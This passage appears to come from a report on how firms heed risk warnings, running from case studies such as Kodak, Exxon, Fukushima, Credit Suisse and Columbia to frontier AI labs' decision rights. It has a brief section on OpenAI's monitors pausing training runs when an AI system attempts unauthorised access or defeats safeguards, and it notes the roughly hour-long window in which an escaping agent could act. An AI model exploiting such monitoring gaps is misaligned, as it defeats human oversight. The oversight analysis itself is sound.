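The Federal Reserve supervised the bank, so it was partly investigating itself. A witness with ties to a banking lobby group told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the published record was "both selective and incomplete". But the finding about the assumptions also reflects badly on the supervisors, who knew about the October changes and planned to examine them in the following year's review. An outside body that receives the warning can evidently be as slow to act as the firm. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that one of its internal reports had noted a broken limit at the end of 2021, yet the supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

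### Kodak had a film business to protect

Kodak's managers seem to have had a good forecast and plenty of time, but acting on it meant competing with film, their most profitable product. Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a digital camera in 1975. In 1981, after Sony announced a filmless camera, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, led a study of whether digital photography could replace film. His team looked at likely equipment costs, picture quality and how well the components would work together. They concluded that digital could replace film, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

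Their timing was good, if a little early. Kodak spent heavily on digital research in the years that followed, but senior managers often used the results to make film more attractive. The best-known example is the Advantix Preview, a film camera with a small digital screen that showed the picture just taken, so users could choose how many prints to order. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

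In *Disruptive technology* (2009), a peer-reviewed case study, Lucas and Goh blame Kodak's slow response on its middle managers, culture and bureaucratic structure. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, puts less blame on the company. He argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that film was so difficult to make that few firms could do it, while almost anyone could buy the parts for a digital camera. If he is right, moving earlier would have taken Kodak out of a very profitable business and into a poor one. Kodak became a leading seller of digital cameras in America around 2005 but made little money from them.

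Protecting film for as long as possible may therefore have been the best available choice for Kodak's shareholders, even though it ended badly. The case is also weaker evidence than the usual telling suggests because outsiders know about the 1981 study mainly from Barabba, who described it in a book thirty years later. He is probably right about what it concluded, but it is hard to tell from one participant's account who read the study or how firmly he pressed them to change course.

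### Exxon's customers and neighbours bore the cost

Kodak's mistake hurt its own shareholders, but Exxon's scientists warned of a harm that would fall almost entirely on people outside the company. In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist, told Exxon's top managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate. A year later he wrote that hard decisions about energy might become critical in five to ten years. Exxon fitted out an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air, and its researchers later built climate models and published results in scientific journals.

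ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming at least as accurately as academic and government modellers did. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the company's scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

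Exxon cut back its climate research in the 1980s and later joined the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against emissions limits. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone and points out that its scientists published their work openly.

Exxon's position resembled that of the firm in the worked release example, which went ahead after an accurate warning because it bore only a tenth of the harm. Exxon's share of the harm from its own products was surely far smaller than that. Neither better forecasts nor a bolder risk function would have helped, unless the risk function could have changed what the company stood to gain. A manager at Exxon could also have argued, with some justification, that if the company pumped less oil, its rivals would pump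 more.

Oil companies did act on the forecasts when their own property was at stake. In the 1990s Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, helped develop the Sable gas field off Nova Scotia. Its engineers allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise from global warming in their designs, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2015. So it seems the industry could use the science, and the obstacle was who would pay for the damage.

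### Did Shell's scenarios change its decisions?

Shell is the usual example of a company that looked ahead and benefited. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and Shell's other planners wrote scenarios in which oil-exporting countries had good reasons to stop raising production, which would make the price of oil jump. Most of the industry expected oil to stay cheap. The planners presented the scenarios to Shell's top managers in 1972, and in late 1973 an embargo and production cuts raised the price roughly fourfold. According to the popular account, Shell adapted faster than its competitors, for instance by holding back on new refineries, and went from being one of the weaker big oil companies to one of the strongest.

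The managers almost certainly heard the warning before the shock, but there is much less evidence that it changed their decisions, and most of it comes from the planners. Wack's own article, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), makes more modest claims than many of the retellings. He wrote that at first no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really responding to the scenarios, which is credible because admitting it went against his interest. He then concentrated on changing how managers saw the world, which he saw as the real purpose of the work.

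There is no similar company without scenarios to compare Shell with, and Shell differed from its rivals in other ways, including how much freedom it gave its national businesses. It also made at least one bad decision in the same period, when it bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it. It is as hard to tell whether the scenarios encouraged that purchase as whether they encouraged the good decisions. The freight workshops, despite their faults, give better evidence that scenarios can change people's advice, because the researchers recorded what each expert thought beforehand, which nobody appears to have done at Shell.

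### Judging warnings after the event

Shell's story became famous because the price of oil rose, and the five failures because something went wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from these cases. Suppose firms receive 1,000 serious warnings, 50 of them true, and acting on a true warning always prevents the disaster. The table compares a world in which firms ignore 80% of warnings with one in which they ignore 20%.

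| | Firms ignore 80% | Firms ignore 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True warning ignored, disaster follows | 40 | 10 |
| True warning heeded, disaster prevented | 10 | 40 |
| False warning ignored, nothing happens | 760 | 190 |
| False warning heeded, money wasted | 190 | 760 |

Someone who investigates only the disasters will find an ignored warning behind every one, in both worlds. A thousand inquiries like the one into Fukushima would not show which world we live in, or how many more false alarms firms would act on if they were more careful, which is 570 in this example.

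People also find it hard to ignore a known outcome when they judge an earlier decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Other volunteers saw similar evidence after learning that the flood had happened, and more than half of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

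If TEPCO had acted on its 2008 tsunami estimate, the Fukushima accident might still have happened. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. But the actual earthquake was much larger than the one in the estimate, with a tsunami magnitude of 9.1 instead of about 8.2. The water beside the buildings was roughly twice as deep as TEPCO's affiliate had calculated, and it also came over the east side of the site, which the estimate had shown staying dry. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected claims against the Japanese state for this reason. The majority reasoned that the regulator would have made TEPCO build a wall to fit the estimate, and that the real tsunami might well have flooded the plant anyway. Judge Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that waterproofing the buildings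 could have prevented the disaster.

If the majority was right, TEPCO could have acted on the warning and still had a meltdown, but that does not mean it was right to wait. The fairest test of a warning uses only what people knew when they received it. A 20% chance in 30 years is about 0.74% a year for the whole trench. Suppose that only a quarter of this applied to the stretch that threatened the plant, and that a sceptical manager gave the committee a one in ten chance of being right about Fukushima. The risk of such a tsunami would still be about 1 in 5,400 a year. The international safety target for existing nuclear plants at the time was less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of severe core damage from all causes. The comparison is rough, because a flood need not damage the core, but even a manager who thought the committee was probably wrong had good reason to add some quick, cheap protection.

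Another company on the same coast did take precautions. After the local government in Ibaraki, south of Fukushima, published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, Japan Atomic Power raised the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai No. 2 plant to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the operators cooled the reactor safely. Few people outside Japan have heard of Tokai No. 2 because it shut down safely.

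The five cases still show how a warning can fail, and a lab could check its own procedures against each of them. To find out how often warnings fail, researchers would have to collect them as they arrive, before anyone knows which are true. A frontier lab could do this easily by logging each warning from its risk staff on the day they give it, along with their recommendation, who decided and what that person did. After a few years, the log would include false alarms as well as warnings that preceded disasters.

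## Which features make a risk function hard to ignore?

A lab could learn from a log of warnings how often it ignores its risk staff, but not how to make them harder to ignore. The best measurements of that come from American banks, because listed banks have to publish some details of who manages risk and what their top executives earn, and their daily share prices show how badly they fared.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used these filings to score the risk functions of 74 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. They published a revised version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. The manuscript for that version (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 companies over a longer period, and some of the results changed.

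### What the index measures

The score, which they call the risk management index, is mostly about the status of the chief risk officer, the person in charge of risk across the whole company. In the later version it has six parts:

| Part of the index | Average over all companies and years |
|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| That person is an executive officer | 40% |
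| That person is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
| The committee met more often than the average committee that year | 44% |

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines the six parts into one number, giving the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. The weights therefore don't reflect which part does most to reduce risk. The pay ratio is also partly guesswork, because companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. When the risk officer wasn't in that group, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed slightly less than the fifth-highest salary. When a company had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if they had it.

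Tail risk is the size of the losses on the worst days. The later version of the paper averages a company's losses over the 5% of trading days each year, about 12 days, on which its own shares did worst. The mean was 4.7% a day. The 2010 version used the worst days for the whole stock market instead, which measures how much a bank loses when the market falls sharply.

The more striking result is in the 2010 version, where a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's index was followed by tail risk 0.62 standard deviations lower the next year. In the later version, the same rise went with tail risk 13.2% below the average, which means shareholders would lose about 4.1% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%. Comparing companies with each other, rather than each company with itself over time, gave a difference of only 5.4%.

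The 0.62 and the 13.2% are in different units, so they can be compared only roughly. They would match only if tail risk had a standard deviation of about one percentage point in the later data. That seems too small for a period that includes 2008, so the effect probably shrank. In 2010, companies with a high index also appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the financial crisis. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

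### Do cautious banks simply choose both?

A cautious bank might hire a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans, without the officer having any effect on the loans. Suppose a cautious bank scores high on the index and loses 3% on its worst days, while a bolder bank scores low and loses 6%. Comparing the two would suggest that strong controls halve losses, even if the whole difference came from the first bank's caution.

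Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself, asking whether it had lower tail risk after years in which its risk management index was higher. This controls for anything about the bank that stays fixed, including a lasting culture of caution, but not for changes in its attitude to risk. If a bank's directors become alarmed, they may promote the risk officer and sell the dangerous assets in the same year.

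To deal with that problem, the researchers predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A scare at one bank should not affect hiring at the others. A higher predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The approach is sensible, but banks of similar size share regulators and lines of business, so the pressures that led other banks to hire may also have reduced a bank's own risk. The prediction was also only moderately strong, scoring 9.2 on a test where the usual rule of thumb is at least 10.

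Ellul and Yerramilli's own data give the rival explanation some support. Some banks suffered large losses in Russia's 1998 debt crisis. Those banks did not strengthen their controls the most afterwards, although one would expect them to, and their index remained lower than other banks' in the following years. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate, which seems right.

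It is even harder to tell which part of the index matters. When they replaced it with separate measures for the officer's relative pay and the board committee, neither had a statistically significant association with tail risk within banks. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits mainly with a better-paid officer. They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found that lenders that paid their risk managers a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults.

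### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the financial crisis, created something close to an experiment. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. When an appointment is required by law, it provides little evidence of a bank's attitude to risk.

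*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took. The researchers compared changes in risk at banks the law affected with changes at banks it didn't, and also compared banks just above and just below the size limit. They explained in a 2023 summary that too few banks were close to the $50 billion limit to run the second comparison for risk officers, so the evidence on risk officers is weaker. According to a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works, banks did start paying more attention to risk, but for reasons unrelated to the two requirements.

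*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Banks required by law to set up a risk committee did not become less risky afterwards. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if the members knew about risk. Interviews suggest that the committees do monitor managers and don't merely approve proposals, but that tasks required by regulators interfere with this monitoring.

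These results weaken the case for requiring AI labs to appoint chief risk officers. They conflict with the index less than they seem to, because the law required banks to have an officer, while much of the index measures how senior and well paid the officer is. By 2008, every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had somebody in the role. Filling the post may achieve little, and giving the officer some standing may achieve more, but nobody has tested this by raising the pay and rank of randomly chosen risk officers.

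### Does it matter who the risk officer reports to?

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to oppose the plans of the person they depend on. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared bank share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at other banks, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

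These figures give only limited support to the case for a direct line to the board. They come from 85 banks, of which seven had an officer reporting to the board and six had one reporting to the chief executive, and the calculation adjusts for 14 other characteristics. One or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the result. Share returns also measure only how the owners fared, as do the profits in Rohrbeck and Kum's study.

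Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference, even in a larger sample of 372 banks. Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each extra meeting a year was associated with better ones. Taken literally, these results imply that a bank did better with a committee than without one only if the committee met more than about six and a half times a year. The average committee met about four times. That threshold is too rough to use as a target, but it fits other evidence that merely having a committee doesn't help.

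Some people in the finance industry doubted that it mattered much whom the head of risk reported to. In *Reporting for duty*, an undated article on the trade site Risk.net, Bimal Patel of the advisory firm RiskMetrics saw no compelling evidence that reporting to the chief executive would have prevented the failures of the financial crisis. He thought communication and the board's ability to oversee managers mattered more. Goldman Sachs came through the crisis better than most of its rivals, and its head of risk reported to the chief financial officer.

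### Credit Suisse ignored its own limits

Credit Suisse had an independent risk department, numerical limits and a group chief risk officer, but it still lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed in March 2021. Archegos did much of its investing through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without having to buy them. It gave the bank margin, a deposit to protect the bank if Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on new swaps to 7.5% of their value, from an average of about 20%.

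Two teams watched the client. One sat inside the business and dealt with Archegos every day. The other belonged to the independent risk department and set the limits. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes what happened when Archegos broke them:

- By July 2020 the bank stood to lose $828 million on Archegos in a simulated market crash. The limit was $250 million.
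- In late August the business asked to replace the crash with a milder scenario called "Bad Week". The risk department agreed, and Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit.
- In September a new committee of senior managers discussed the client, set no deadline and did not return to the subject for almost six months.
- Early in 2021 the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating. It also doubled the limit to $500 million.

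The change of scenario resembles the change Silicon Valley Bank made to its models a year and a half later, but at Credit Suisse the independent department had to agree, and it did. Archegos was also more than 25 times over the limit on another measure, but the department's staff had reason to doubt that figure because the bank had recently changed how it was calculated.

In February 2021, software engineers told the head of the in-business team, who had previously covered Archegos as a salesman, that applying the bank's usual rules to the swaps would require Archegos to deposit another $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told the risk department about this figure. He asked for a proposal under less strict rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

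A junior analyst in the risk department saw the danger and told his supervisor that the in-business team lacked the backbone to refuse a client. His seniors backed junior staff's concerns without much urgency. The group chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

A committee of the bank's directors wrote this account with an outside law firm, and the directors had an interest in finding that nobody had told them about the risk. The committee's central finding was that the bank's systems had identified the risk, but the staff who received the warnings did too little. That finding is still credible, because it embarrasses the bank and the committee had more than 80 interviews and ten million documents to draw on.

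Ellul and Yerramilli's index could not have detected most of these faults. It has no item for whether a client may keep trading after breaking a limit. At Credit Suisse, trading continued unless somebody stopped it, so postponing a decision allowed the client to keep trading.

### Columbia and the engineers who had to prove danger

NASA's shuttle engineers were in a similar position in January 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and some of the engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. The mission's managers did not obtain the pictures. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

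In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised managers for expecting engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody has to prove it is safe. Without pictures, the engineers could not prove it was unsafe. The shuttle programme's managers were also responsible for its costs and schedule, and NASA was under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. The safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding.

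The board therefore called for an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Only this authority would be able to set technical requirements or waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. This role goes well beyond advice, because a programme manager who wanted an exception would have to get approval from someone who gained nothing from launching on time.

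The diagnosis is persuasive, but the recommendation rests on very few accidents, and NASA's later record is too short to confirm it. The shuttle lost two crews in 113 flights, then flew 22 more missions without losing another. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

### The features and the evidence for them

The bank studies and the two cases suggest the following features. "Measured" means researchers have compared firms with and without the feature, and "argued" means the support comes from cases or reasoning.

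| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The head of risk reports to the board | Measured, but with only seven banks in Aebi and colleagues |
| The head of risk is senior and well paid | Measured as part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index; unclear on its own |
| The board's risk committee is experienced and meets often | Measured in the index; Aebi and colleagues also found that frequency helped |
| Pay and budget don't depend on the product | Argued, from Columbia |
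| Risk staff can get any information they ask for | Argued, from Columbia and Credit Suisse |
| They give their view before the company commits money and dates | Argued |
| The work waits if nobody decides | Argued, from Columbia, Credit Suisse and TEPCO |
| Staff can appeal over their managers' heads | Argued, from Credit Suisse |
| Anyone who overrides the advice gives written reasons | Argued |

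The index measures features that banks publish, which may not be the ones that matter most. For example, it records how much the risk officer earns, but the argument about independence is that the officer's pay should not rise when the company takes more risk. A highly paid officer whose bonus depends on sales would still score well.

A risk function needs a right to information because otherwise the people closest to the product choose what to pass on. The risk department at Credit Suisse could not have asked about a $3 billion estimate it had never heard of, so it needed direct access to the engineers' calculations.

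The worked example of the firm that bore a tenth of the harm shows why timing matters. That firm released a model unless the chance that it was unsafe exceeded about 53%. Suppose the firm has already announced a launch date, and breaking that promise makes holding the model worth −3 instead of 0. It now releases the model unless that chance exceeds about 68%, so the risk staff need much stronger evidence to stop the same model.

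If a company could adopt only one feature, the default would be a good choice. Credit Suisse could have had a rule that a client over its limit may not add to its positions until someone senior signs an exception. Archegos was over its limit for about eight months, and under such a rule, delays would have protected the bank by keeping Archegos from adding to its positions. The rule also takes few resources, though the company must stop the business side from raising the limit whenever a client reaches it.

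Rights of appeal and written reasons have more modest effects. The Credit Suisse analyst raised his concerns with his supervisor and with the team he was worried about. A right of appeal would have let him go to the group chief risk officer in September 2020, six months before the default. Written reasons make it slightly harder to order an override, and they leave a record that others can check. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had changed some of the foam on its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials put their objections in writing but accepted the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he knew what he was overruling, and it was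 clear afterwards that the decision was his.

### A veto can go unused

Giving the head of risk a veto, as some people propose, may not stop more bad launches than giving them an advisory role. The more the head of risk can block, the more the chief executive will care who gets the job, and they may choose someone agreeable. Suppose ten launches ought not to happen. A candid adviser who objects to eight of them and persuades the chief executive half the time stops four, while an agreeable person with a veto who objects to three stops three. Someone with a veto also takes the blame for every delay and gets little credit for preventing accidents, so even a brave appointee may become cautious about using it.

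Credit Suisse had something close to a veto. In February 2021 staff gave instructions that no money should go to Archegos without approval from both the business and the risk department. In March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its surplus margin, and both approved the payments. (The bank may have had no legal right to keep that money, but it did have the right to demand more margin at three days' notice.)

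The usual remedy is to let the board appoint and dismiss the head of risk, but the board may want growth as much as the chief executive does. Among Aebi and colleagues' 372 banks, those with more finance experts on the board tended to do worse in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed banks to please shareholders by taking risks that later turned out badly. Ellul and Yerramilli found that an experienced risk committee was associated with lower risk, so the evidence on expert directors is mixed.

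A hold that only a named senior person can lift is probably better than a pure veto. The risk staff don't need the courage to overrule the chief executive, because the chief executive has to sign to go ahead. Somebody still has to declare that the hold applies. Deciding in advance what triggers it helps, provided that the people who want the launch can't change those criteria.

### Separate teams and embedded ones

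A separate team may also know too little to be worth listening to. At Credit Suisse, the in-business team talked constantly to the traders and to Archegos, and it was the team that learned of the $3 billion figure. The independent department had confidential information about Archegos's cash and total wealth that the business could not see. Each team therefore lacked information it needed, and the in-business team, which knew more about margin, also had the stronger reason to keep the client happy.

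At NASA, engineers working on the shuttle worried most about Columbia's wing, and the safety staff contributed little. Moving everyone who cares about risk into a separate office could therefore mean that none of them are present when the first signs of a problem appear. This is likely to matter more at a frontier lab than at a bank, because the methods for testing a model change with the model, and people who don't work on it may not know what to look for. Labs face this choice in practice, and OpenAI has reorganised its Preparedness team, which assesses severe dangers.

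None of these bank studies compared embedded teams with separate ones, so the choice has to rest on the cases. Those support a mixture, in which risk staff sit with the developers and see the same data, but someone outside the project hires them, sets their pay and decides on their promotion. NASA eventually adopted a similar arrangement, in which technical authorities work closely with each programme but are funded from outside it and have their own reporting line to the top of the agency. People who work together for years may still come to think alike, whoever pays them, so it would make sense to rotate some staff and have outsiders repeat a few assessments.

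## Who decides at the frontier labs, and what can a risk team block?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's risk function. At Anthropic, the chief executive seems to need the signature of the officer who carries out the safety framework. Neither company lets the people who test a model stop its release themselves. Directors have a say at both companies, but they mostly review decisions executives have already made.

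### OpenAI's advisory group

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who makes decisions. OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but on 1 September it was still using the document's thresholds to rate the Astra model. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

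Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run the automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

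The group does approve the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and in unclear cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. But OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". If the group held back its recommendation until someone ran a better test, the chief executive could launch without it. The clause isn't limited to emergencies. It is reasonable that a slow committee should not be able to hold up an urgent decision, including an urgent shutdown, but the framework already has a fast track for those.

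The chief executive also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Members serve for one year. Short terms bring in fresh people, but they also let the chief executive get rid of a persistent objector by waiting a few months. The group's lack of a veto may reduce this problem a little, because it makes agreeable members less useful to the chief executive. Overriding the group also carries some risk for the chief executive, because OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information.

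The process is built around deployment. It also covers a new AI agent that only OpenAI's staff will use, if the agent is substantially more capable than earlier ones, and it can cover a model partway through training if forecasts suggest severe risk. But nobody has to get the group's advice before starting an ordinary training run. Under the general rule, the chief executive would also be the one to order the promised halt to work on a Critical model. OpenAI wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would help fill the gap in oversight of training, but in September 2026 it was still working on the framework. The effect of this requirement would depend largely on who has to approve the documentation.

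### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from management, but under the April 2025 framework only the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Under those terms, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

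The committee has also become more independent of management. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several employees who ran safety, security and research. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by September Altman had left the committee, so he no longer reviewed his own decisions, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's governance framework, the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

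If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands, so the directors must learn of a problem early enough to act. But they get much of their information from the executives they supervise. Credit Suisse's group chief risk officer learned about Archegos too late for formal authority to be much use.

### A rule that stops work at OpenAI

OpenAI has a clearer default to stop during training and testing. Its automated monitors look for warning signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

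The run stops if the evidence remains unclear, which reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced over Columbia. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time if an AI agent has already got out of its testing environment.

For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. It doesn't apply to releases. OpenAI's description doesn't specify which of the three teams makes the final decision or who can restart the work, which matters because the research team may want to resume its run. Researchers also can't use the rule to act on a concern that the monitors haven't flagged.

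### Anthropic's second signature

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. The company then asks other staff to criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors.

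Sending the criticism upwards with the report is a good idea, because staff then don't have to rely on a supervisor to pass it on, as the junior analyst at Credit Suisse had to. An Anthropic employee who finds a flaw in a risk report should be able to get the objection to the chief executive and later to the directors, although the directors will see it only after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision.

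The officer's duties also include approving relevant decisions about developing or deploying models. Read literally, this lets the officer block a decision by refusing to approve it, which neither OpenAI's advisory group nor its chair can do. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The officer would have much less power to block decisions if the chief executive could replace them for refusing.

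Risk reports also don't come out with each new model, so an ordinary launch doesn't have to wait for the next one. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis with the release. If it judges that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, so staff could be using the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risks. The policy has no procedure for reviewing these decisions that is as detailed as the one for risk reports, though the officer may well examine each decision carefully beforehand.

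### What Anthropic's trustees can do

Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that the Trust gained new powers on 29 April. The trustees can now request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. It must also brief them regularly. The power to approve reviewers may prove the most useful, because a company that picks its own reviewer can easily find a friendly one. Anthropic has ruled out organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal relationships there. It also wants to avoid organisations whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI labs.

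The reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may therefore arrive more than five weeks after the directors received the report, which the chief executive and the officer had approved even earlier. Anthropic hopes outside reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, but does not require this. For now, an outside reviewer can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but will usually comment too late to affect the current one.

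The board and the Trust can stop Anthropic by withholding approval in one situation. Both must approve the risk report if the company concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, but justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's. This is the strongest check in either company's published framework, because Anthropic has no approval if the overseers don't respond, and the trustees could ask for an outside review and wait for the result before voting.

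Its weak point is the trigger. Somebody has to judge that the argument about other companies plays a "major role" in the decision, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could rest their case on the claim that the risk is low in absolute terms. They would have to defend that claim in the report, where staff could attack it. At least 200 employees receive the full text and the rest of the regular staff a lightly redacted one. (Until July, all regular staff were due to receive the full text. Anthropic narrowed the circle because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing.)

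At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the rules, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, as with launches. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore overrule the group on a model and on the rules for judging the next one, though the board can reverse either decision.

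### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies gave less detail about decision rights in the frameworks they published in 2025, and they may have changed their arrangements since.

Google DeepMind has a useful default of not releasing a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds until an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025, the company extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal use. In an earlier version of its framework, it named three internal councils that could review its response to a dangerous model, but did not explain who sat on them or whether its chief executive could overrule them.

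At Microsoft, staff send a risk assessment and a recommendation to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who decide whether to deploy the model. The company also mentions internal audit and board oversight. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Neither company describes a case in which risk staff could block the executives, although both have committed to stopping work on models whose risks they cannot reduce enough.

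xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote of giving individual risks an "owner" and of possibly shutting a system down in an emergency. It did not identify who approves a release or who could reverse the approval, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether a risk owner has any authority over a launch.

### How the two fuller frameworks compare

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's published arrangements with the features that the bank studies and accident inquiries suggested. The other four companies gave too little detail to fill most of the rows.

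| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The head of risk reports to the board | No; the advisory group reports to the chief executive | Not stated; the officer shares decisions with the board and the Trust |
| The head of risk is senior and well paid | The group consists of company leaders; pay not stated | The officer decides jointly with the chief executive; pay not stated |
| An experienced board committee meets often | There is a committee; frequency not stated | The board and the Trust receive each risk report; no committee named |
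| Pay and budget don't depend on the product | The chief executive allocates resources; pay not stated | The officer oversees resources; pay not stated |
| Risk staff can get any information | The group can ask for more tests and outside opinions | No general right stated |
| They give their view before the company commits itself | Before release, but not clearly before training | The officer approves relevant decisions; timing not stated |
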